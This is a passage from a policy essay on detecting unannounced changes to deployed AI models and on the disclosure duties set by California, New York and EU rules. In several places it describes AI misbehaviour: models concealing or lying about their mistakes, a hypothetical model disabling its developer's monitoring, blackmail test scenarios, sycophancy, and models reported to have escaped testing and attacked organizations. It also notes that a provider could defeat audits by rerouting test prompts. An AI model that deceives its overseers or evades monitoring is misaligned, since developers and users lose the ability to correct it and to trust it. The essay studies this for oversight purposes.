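Frequent checks can produce many false alarms. A tester who checked every hour with a 5 percent false alarm rate would get about 438 a year from a model that never changed. The 2025 study reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above the service's usual level. Other methods add up the evidence from successive checks and raise an alarm only when the total is high enough.

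### Testing for one flagged behavior

All these tests respond to any change, so they can't show whether a particular fault has gone. For that, a tester has to count how often the fault occurs before and after. The number of prompts needed for each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of bad answers from the old version, and p₂ is the share from the new one. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent false alarm rate, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of catching a real change.

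Suppose a model lies about its mistakes in 4 percent of its answers to a certain kind of request, and its developer reduces this to 1 percent:

n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 420

The tester needs about 420 prompts for each version, and would expect about 17 bad answers from the old one and 4 from the new. One person could read all of the roughly 840 answers in a few days.

If a rarer fault falls from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent, the same formula gives about 10,600 prompts for each version, even though the improvement is proportionally larger. The tester would expect only about 11 bad answers from the old version and one from the new, and with so few the formula is only a rough guide. A tester who stopped at 420 prompts would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no bad answers from the old version.

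In their 2023 study of ChatGPT, Chen and colleagues asked each version 100 sensitive questions that it was not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21 percent of them in March and 5 percent in June. By the formula, about 65 questions would have been enough to detect that fall. GPT-3.5 rose from 2 to 8 percent. Detecting that rise would have taken about 200 questions, so it could more easily be due to chance.

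A tester can sometimes stop early. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) describe a test in which an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on differences between the two versions' scores for a behavior such as toxic language. If the versions behave alike, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching $20, however long the betting goes on. The tester can therefore check the total after every batch and report a change once it reaches $20.

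Researchers tried this test on three open-weight models after training away some of the models' safety behavior. Using up to 2,000 answers, it caught almost 80 percent of even the least altered versions of Llama 3, with a false alarm rate below 5 percent. The test can also be set to ignore differences too small to matter.

These calculations assume that the tester knows which prompts trigger the fault. If the developer found it in private tests, outsiders may not know those prompts.

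### What a test can miss

A test covers only the prompts in it, but it can still reveal retraining aimed at other tasks, because retraining tends to affect a model's responses to all prompts. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code and could detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia articles.

A filter that acts only on certain subjects is much harder to find. Anthropic expected its hidden limits on Fable 5 to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. A tester who sent 250 ordinary requests would have had a 93 percent chance of never triggering the limits. For similar reasons, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to well-known models, warned that passing Gao's test does not prove that a company is serving the right model.

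A provider that wanted to avoid detection could also recognize the test prompts and send them to the original model. Cai and colleagues pointed out that this would defeat any test built on well-known questions.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reviewed nine companies that offer their own models and found that six had contract terms that might restrict outside testing. Cohere bars benchmarking outright. The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have broader rules against competing uses, which might cover safety tests.

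### A change without a reason

Even a clear test result has many possible causes. Honest providers choose their own temperatures, system prompts and serving software, usually without documenting them, and *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that a simple comparison can mistake those choices for a different model. In December 2025, the monitoring system described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) flagged a change at the provider Parasail. The company explained that a machine had failed and it had moved the model to another supplier's hardware.

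Researchers have tried to make tests more selective. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged 78 percent of cases in which a different model was answering, and only 8 percent of cases in which the same model ran at a slightly different temperature. But it also flagged 61 percent of cases in which only the model's reasoning effort had changed, the setting that Anthropic lowered in Claude Code in 2026. A user who got a positive result could not have known whether the model had been replaced or was the same one running at lower reasoning effort.

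The pattern of a change can still hint at its cause. If a model stops lying about its mistakes but answers everything else as before, a targeted fix is more likely than new hardware. At one provider, Chauvin and colleagues saw the tokens change while their probabilities stayed the same, and inferred that the provider had probably altered only how it converted tokens into text. Outsiders can use such clues to infer what a developer did, but can learn little from them about what it knew or why it acted, just as they could not learn DeGiorgio's motive from the longer plunger.

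Asking providers has not helped much either. When the same researchers asked about suspected changes in the summer of 2025, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

### What better records would add

Keeping old versions available would help most, because testers could ask them new questions. In the argument over GPT-4, critics could test composite numbers on both the March and June snapshots because OpenAI still offered them. Outsiders could not run new tests on the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

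Some tests work only for open-weight models. The one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), for example, compares a service with a genuine copy of the model on the tester's own computer. Developers of closed models could make some comparisons possible without publishing their weights by keeping old versions available to approved testers.

With published version identifiers, users would at least know when to test again. All nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's review offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. Over 19 months, DeepSeek changed the model behind the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases. None of the seven companies that also ran a chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using.

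An identifier reveals a change only if the company updates it, and GM kept the same part number when it made the switch's plunger longer. A hash is more reliable because it is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one digit of the file produces a different code. If GM's part numbers had worked this way, the longer plunger would have changed the number automatically. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each version of a model by a hash and keeps old versions available.

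A developer could publish a signed and dated list of hashes of its model weights without revealing the weights. In a later dispute, an investigator with access to the files could check which version was in use on a given day, and whether the developer changed it before or after a complaint. The list would also need to cover system prompts and filters.

Users would still have to trust that the model answering them was the one on the list. None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to verify this. Cai and colleagues suggest running models on processors with a sealed area that can issue a certificate identifying the software and weights inside it. Users would then have to trust the chip's maker rather than the company running the model.

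In a trial with a small Llama model, the certification system reduced total output by less than 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests, although the first token took 16 percent longer. The slowdown looks manageable, at least for small models, but providers would have to adopt the system voluntarily and publish hashes for users to check against. The certificate would prove which weights produced an answer, but users would still need the developer to explain why it had replaced the previous ones.

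## What disclosure duties apply to changes in AI models?

None of the three main laws on advanced AI models requires developers to tell users why they changed a model. The European Union's comes closest, because developers that follow its code of practice have to explain some changes to the regulator. California requires developers to publish a report on a substantially modified model but not to explain why they modified it, and New York will do the same from January 2027.

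Suppose a developer tests a model that the public already uses and finds that it sometimes behaves deceptively. The developer knows of no resulting harm, retrains the model to remove the behavior and releases the new version under the same name. Whether the developer must report anything depends on whom the model deceived, how the developer found out and how dangerous the deception could have been.

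### California's report on modified models

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) was enacted in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Later fine-tuning counts toward that total. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

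A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a few other basic facts. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer can put all of this in a system card.

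The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a modification is big enough to need a report. That lets these companies set their own thresholds, although the state can penalize them for not following their frameworks. A developer could also argue that a new system prompt, filter or routing rule leaves the model itself unmodified, even though any of these can change the answers people get.

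In the test case, then, the developer owes the public a report only if its own framework treats the retraining as substantial. Even then, it doesn't have to say why it retrained the model. The reason might still come out if the deception affected the risk assessments that a large developer has to summarize. By contrast, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish a justification within 30 days.

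### When deception counts as an incident

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. Legislators narrowed some of the categories in that direction while the bill was pending, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The fourth kind, deception, requires no harm but must meet three other conditions. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, it must have done so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and the way it did so must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.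 The State of California defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading its developer's control.

A model that lies to users about its mistakes therefore doesn't create a reportable incident, however often it lies. But if a model switched off its developer's monitoring software during an ordinary programming test, the developer would have to report it, provided the catastrophic risk had also risen. The developer wouldn't have to report the same behavior in a scenario built to see whether the model would do this.

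There is a decent argument for exempting deliberate tests from disclosure. Researchers design them to produce bad behavior, and a company that had to report every instance might run fewer tests. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, for example, were useful because they made several models fail. The argument is weaker once a company takes a test result seriously enough to retrain a model that the public is using. If the duty to disclose began with the retraining rather than the test result, researchers could still test freely and the duty would still cover the important cases.

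The incident report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the model was in internal use. The developer doesn't have to mention a repair. The report is also exempt from California's public records law, so users would learn of it only if the developer or the state told them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that anonymizes and combines the incidents.

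Normally every three months, large developers must separately send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries, which are also confidential, could include a serious case of deception even if it did not qualify as an incident.

California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers. The law sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers.

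The penalty also applies to false statements. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. So a large developer that repaired a dangerous form of deception but told customers it had only improved the model's reliability might be breaking the law. Saying nothing about the repair would be safer, at least under this provision.

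Under SB 53, a developer can't retaliate against staff responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report to the attorney general or a federal authority that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law. This could help an engineer who knew of a concealed incident, but it would do little for one who knew of a lawful but unannounced repair to a less dangerous fault.

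### New York's 72 hours

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) brought New York's law close to California's SB 53, with essentially the same size thresholds, transparency report and four kinds of critical safety incident. The law applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. In the test case, the developer would have the same duties as in California. It would have to publish a report if it considers the modification substantial, and file an incident report only for a dangerous kind of deception that it wasn't deliberately testing for.

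The main difference is the deadline. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, starting when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. GM's recall committee could put off a decision for months while the staff below it already knew about the airbags. Under New York's wording, a developer cannot delay the deadline by postponing a formal finding, though the state would still have to prove what the company knew and when.

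The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers are liable. As in California, the incident reports stay out of public records. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the codified reporting section, requires the office to publish combined, anonymized figures every year from 2028.

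An earlier version of the act defined a reportable "safety incident" more broadly. It included a frontier model acting on its own without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That definition might have covered the test case even without any harm or deception of the developer. The final act also dropped requirements for outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

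Regulation could restore some of this. The New York State Senate gave the new office power to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Without waiting for the legislature, the office could perhaps use that power to make developers explain safety-related changes.

### Could the federal government override the states?

Federal action could still override both state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to legislate.

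A House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

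House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

An override would not necessarily reduce developers' duties. Both states can already let a developer comply with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of their own if the federal rule is at least as strict, although New York would still require a copy of each report. A federal law would weaken disclosure if it removed the state duties and replaced them with weaker ones or none.

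### The EU's updated model reports

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of yearly sales. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be $15 million, which is 15 times California's maximum for one violation.

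The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance some other way. Under the code, the duty to report serious incidents generally depends on harm. A developer has two days after learning of its model's involvement to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The test case involves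 none of these, so the developer wouldn't have to file an incident report.

Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a developer that has signed the code must give the AI Office a Model Report, which covers the model, its risks and why those risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has become materially unsound. The code's examples include a material change in the model's "propensities", such as through further training, and any development suggesting that the earlier risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

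If the deception was serious enough to matter to systemic risk, the developer would have to update the report whether or not it changed the model, because the test had shown that the old assessment missed something. The developer might argue that retraining made the model safer and so left the justification intact, but that would be true only of the new version. The developer would have a better case for leaving the report alone if the model had merely told users it had run a test when it hadn't.

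An updated report has to include a changelog describing "how and why" the developer updated it. Strictly, the developer has to explain only why it changed the report, not why it changed the model. In the test case, it would be hard to explain one without the other, because the developer could hardly explain why its old assessment was wrong without mentioning the deception. The developer would also have to describe its safety measures and their limits. One limit the code mentions is that training on examples of bad behavior can make later instances harder to identify. Anthropic's researchers had this worry about their first remedy for blackmail.

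The developer must give the AI Office access to the updated report, normally in full, within five business days of its confirmation. Users have no general right to read it. A fully compliant developer could therefore explain the retraining to the regulator without telling its customers.

### Fixing first and reporting later

The code is stricter when a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an updated report. The developer must finish the risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed model. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the safety chapter as a whole goes far beyond current industry practice.

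Requiring a report before a model can be changed could slow an urgent repair. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, for example, users would have gained nothing from keeping the faulty version while OpenAI finished a report.

The code only partly solves this problem. A developer doesn't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still hold, so returning to a version it has already assessed should take little extra work. It can also restrict or withdraw the faulty model in the meantime. If it is acting in good faith, it can send the AI Office an interim report and delay the full one by up to 15 business days. But this gives it more time only to submit the report, not to assess the risks, so a newly retrained model could still have to wait for its assessment.

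The medical device rule is better designed for urgent repairs because it lets the manufacturer begin the correction before reporting it. A similar rule for AI would need to limit what counts as urgent. Retraining can introduce new faults, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, so a developer shouldn't be able to skip testing by calling every update a safety fix. The exception could cover rollbacks, temporary filters and prompt changes, followed by a full assessment before any permanent retraining.

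Developers may also fear that a report will count against them in court. Under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A similar provision for safety-related changes would remove one reason not to report them, though claimants could still use the facts in the report.

### The Commission's inquiries

The first test of the EU's enforcement powers concerns models that misbehaved during testing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models had breached the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. The AI Office then requested information from both companies. It had found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report.

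On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission loses that argument, the Act may place few duties on developers regarding what they find before they release a model. The developer in the test case would have a weaker claim to the exemption, because the public was already using the model it tested.

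### The test case under each rule

| Duty | In force in December 2026? | Is a report due? | Recipient and deadline | Must the developer give its reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: transparency report | Yes | Only if the retraining is a substantial modification under the developer's framework | The public, by the new version's release | No |
| California: incident report | Yes | Only if the model deceived its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed for this, and catastrophic risk rose | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | It must describe the incident but not the retraining |
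| New York: transparency report | From January 2027 | As in California | The public, by the new version's release | No |
| New York: incident report | From January 2027 | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | As in California |
| EU: serious incident report | Yes | No, because there is no known harm | None | No |
| EU code: updated Model Report | Yes, for developers that follow the code | Probably, if the deception bears on systemic risk | AI Office, within five business days of the confirmed update | In effect, yes, but only to the regulator |

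If the model had lied only to its users, and about ordinary matters, the developer could probably retrain it without explaining the change to anyone. All three regimes focus on very large harms, and most faults that users care about fall below that level. For example, GPT-4o's sycophancy could worsen a vulnerable person's state of mind, but it would be hard to fit into California's definition of catastrophic risk.

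### Changelogs and incident databases

Researchers have long suggested simpler records that don't depend on a catastrophe. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a short document to accompany each model. Much like a changelog, it would identify the version and explain how it differs from earlier ones, partly so that people could connect known bugs with the right version. Most of the companies in Abraham and Bucknall's review did not even list which snapshot each alias pointed to, and such a list would not include the reasons for a change.

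An incident database helps developers avoid repeating each other's mistakes. McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021) describes a public collection of AI failures modeled partly on aviation's accident records. But a database compiled from news reports will mostly contain harms and failures that people noticed. It would include the developer's private finding in the test case only if the developer submitted it.

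If developers had to report every change, regulators might receive more than they could read, as NHTSA did. Far fewer companies would be reporting, though. The experts who drafted the EU code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Suppose that 15 companies each offered ten models and gave every model five major updates a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o:

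15 × 10 × 5 = 750 reports a year

The AI Office would receive about three reports per working day. The drafters wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, each of whom would handle seven or eight reports a year. That workload looks manageable, but it would not be if developers had to report every edit to a prompt. The drafters also warned that hundreds of models might soon cross the EU's computing threshold.

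A materiality threshold, which exempts changes too small to matter, would limit the number of reports. The size of a change is a poor measure by itself, since a one-line prompt can alter a model's behavior and a long training run may barely affect safety. The developer's reason for the change would be a better test. The developer would have to report a change to a public model if it made the change because it had found unsafe or misaligned behavior above an agreed level of frequency or severity. For borderline cases, the developer could keep a written justification for not reporting, as medical device makers do, and the regulator could inspect a sample.

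This threshold would still depend on the developer's honesty about its motives, since a company could call a safety fix a general improvement. Doing so would be riskier if the company had to keep internal test results and outsiders could read them.

### Outside evaluators with access

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give independent evaluators inside access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

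OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators are better placed than any outside tester to learn why a company changed a model, because they may be able to see internal test results and talk to the people who made the decision. But access doesn't guarantee that they will look. GM's monitor had no duty to check how the company tracked changes to parts. An evaluator assigned to study a new model's hacking skills could likewise miss a repair to an older model. It would help to give at least one evaluator a standing right to see the log of changes to public models and the tests that prompted them.

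The arrangements also depend on the companies' consent. A company could narrow an agreement or decline to renew it, and other developers have no obligation to make similar ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed making some of this compulsory. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. It would let the government block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

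David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves. Rules on training could well have that effect. The charge is less convincing against a duty to explain repairs, because that duty would cost little and could apply only to companies above a revenue threshold. But most of Amodei's measures concern new and more powerful models. They would reveal an unannounced repair only if the evaluators had the right to examine changes to existing models.

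The EU code also gives outside evaluators some rights. Developers that follow it must give an adequate number of them free access to their most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safety measures, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and ordinarily can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But the access rights are for models on the market, so an evaluator who wanted to compare a repaired model with its withdrawn predecessor could not rely on them.

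### What a useful notice would contain

A notice of a safety-related change can be short. Here is an invented one for the test case, assuming that the model had concealed its mistakes from users:

> On 3 March at 14:00 UTC we replaced the weights behind the name Model A in our app and API. The previous version, in use since 10 January, concealed its mistakes in 4 percent of long programming tasks in our tests. The new version does so in 1 percent of those tasks, and in 2 percent of tasks unlike the ones we trained it on. We did not change the system prompt or filters. Model B has the same fault in about 3 percent of tasks, and we have not yet corrected it. Customers who used Model A for programming should check work it reported as finished. Approved testers can use the old version until 3 September. We are withholding the prompts that trigger the fault most reliably until 1 June.

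The dates let customers work out which of their results came from the faulty version. The result on unfamiliar tasks matters more than the 1 percent, because it shows whether the repair works beyond the developer's own test. The sentence about Model B may be the most valuable to a customer, though a company would most like to leave it out. A developer should also report how many tasks it ran, so readers can judge whether the fall could be due to chance.

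Such a notice could help attackers. Someone who learned that Model B still hid its mistakes might try to use it to put bad code into other people's software. The danger is greater for faults that people can exploit at will, such as a phrase that turns off a filter on biological weapons. For such faults, the developer could file the details confidentially with a regulator and publish only a general description until it had repaired the related models. The EU code's 30-business-day limit for outside evaluators would be a reasonable starting point for the delay, with extensions when publication would clearly add to the danger.

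Delay also harms customers, who go on trusting a model that the developer knows to be unreliable. When a fault appears without any attacker, as concealed mistakes do, a warning helps ordinary users more than it helps attackers. The developer can warn users before it has a fix, as GM could have done in 2012.

Trade secrets are an easier problem, because customers need to know what the model did and how well the repair worked, not which data or training method the developer used. Moonshot, for instance, could report the effect of its cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro without publishing the material it removed. For cases where a company does need to withhold something, California already has a workable rule for safety documents. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information, and keep the full text for five years. A regulator or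 an embedded evaluator would need the right to read that text, because otherwise the company alone would decide what counts as a secret.
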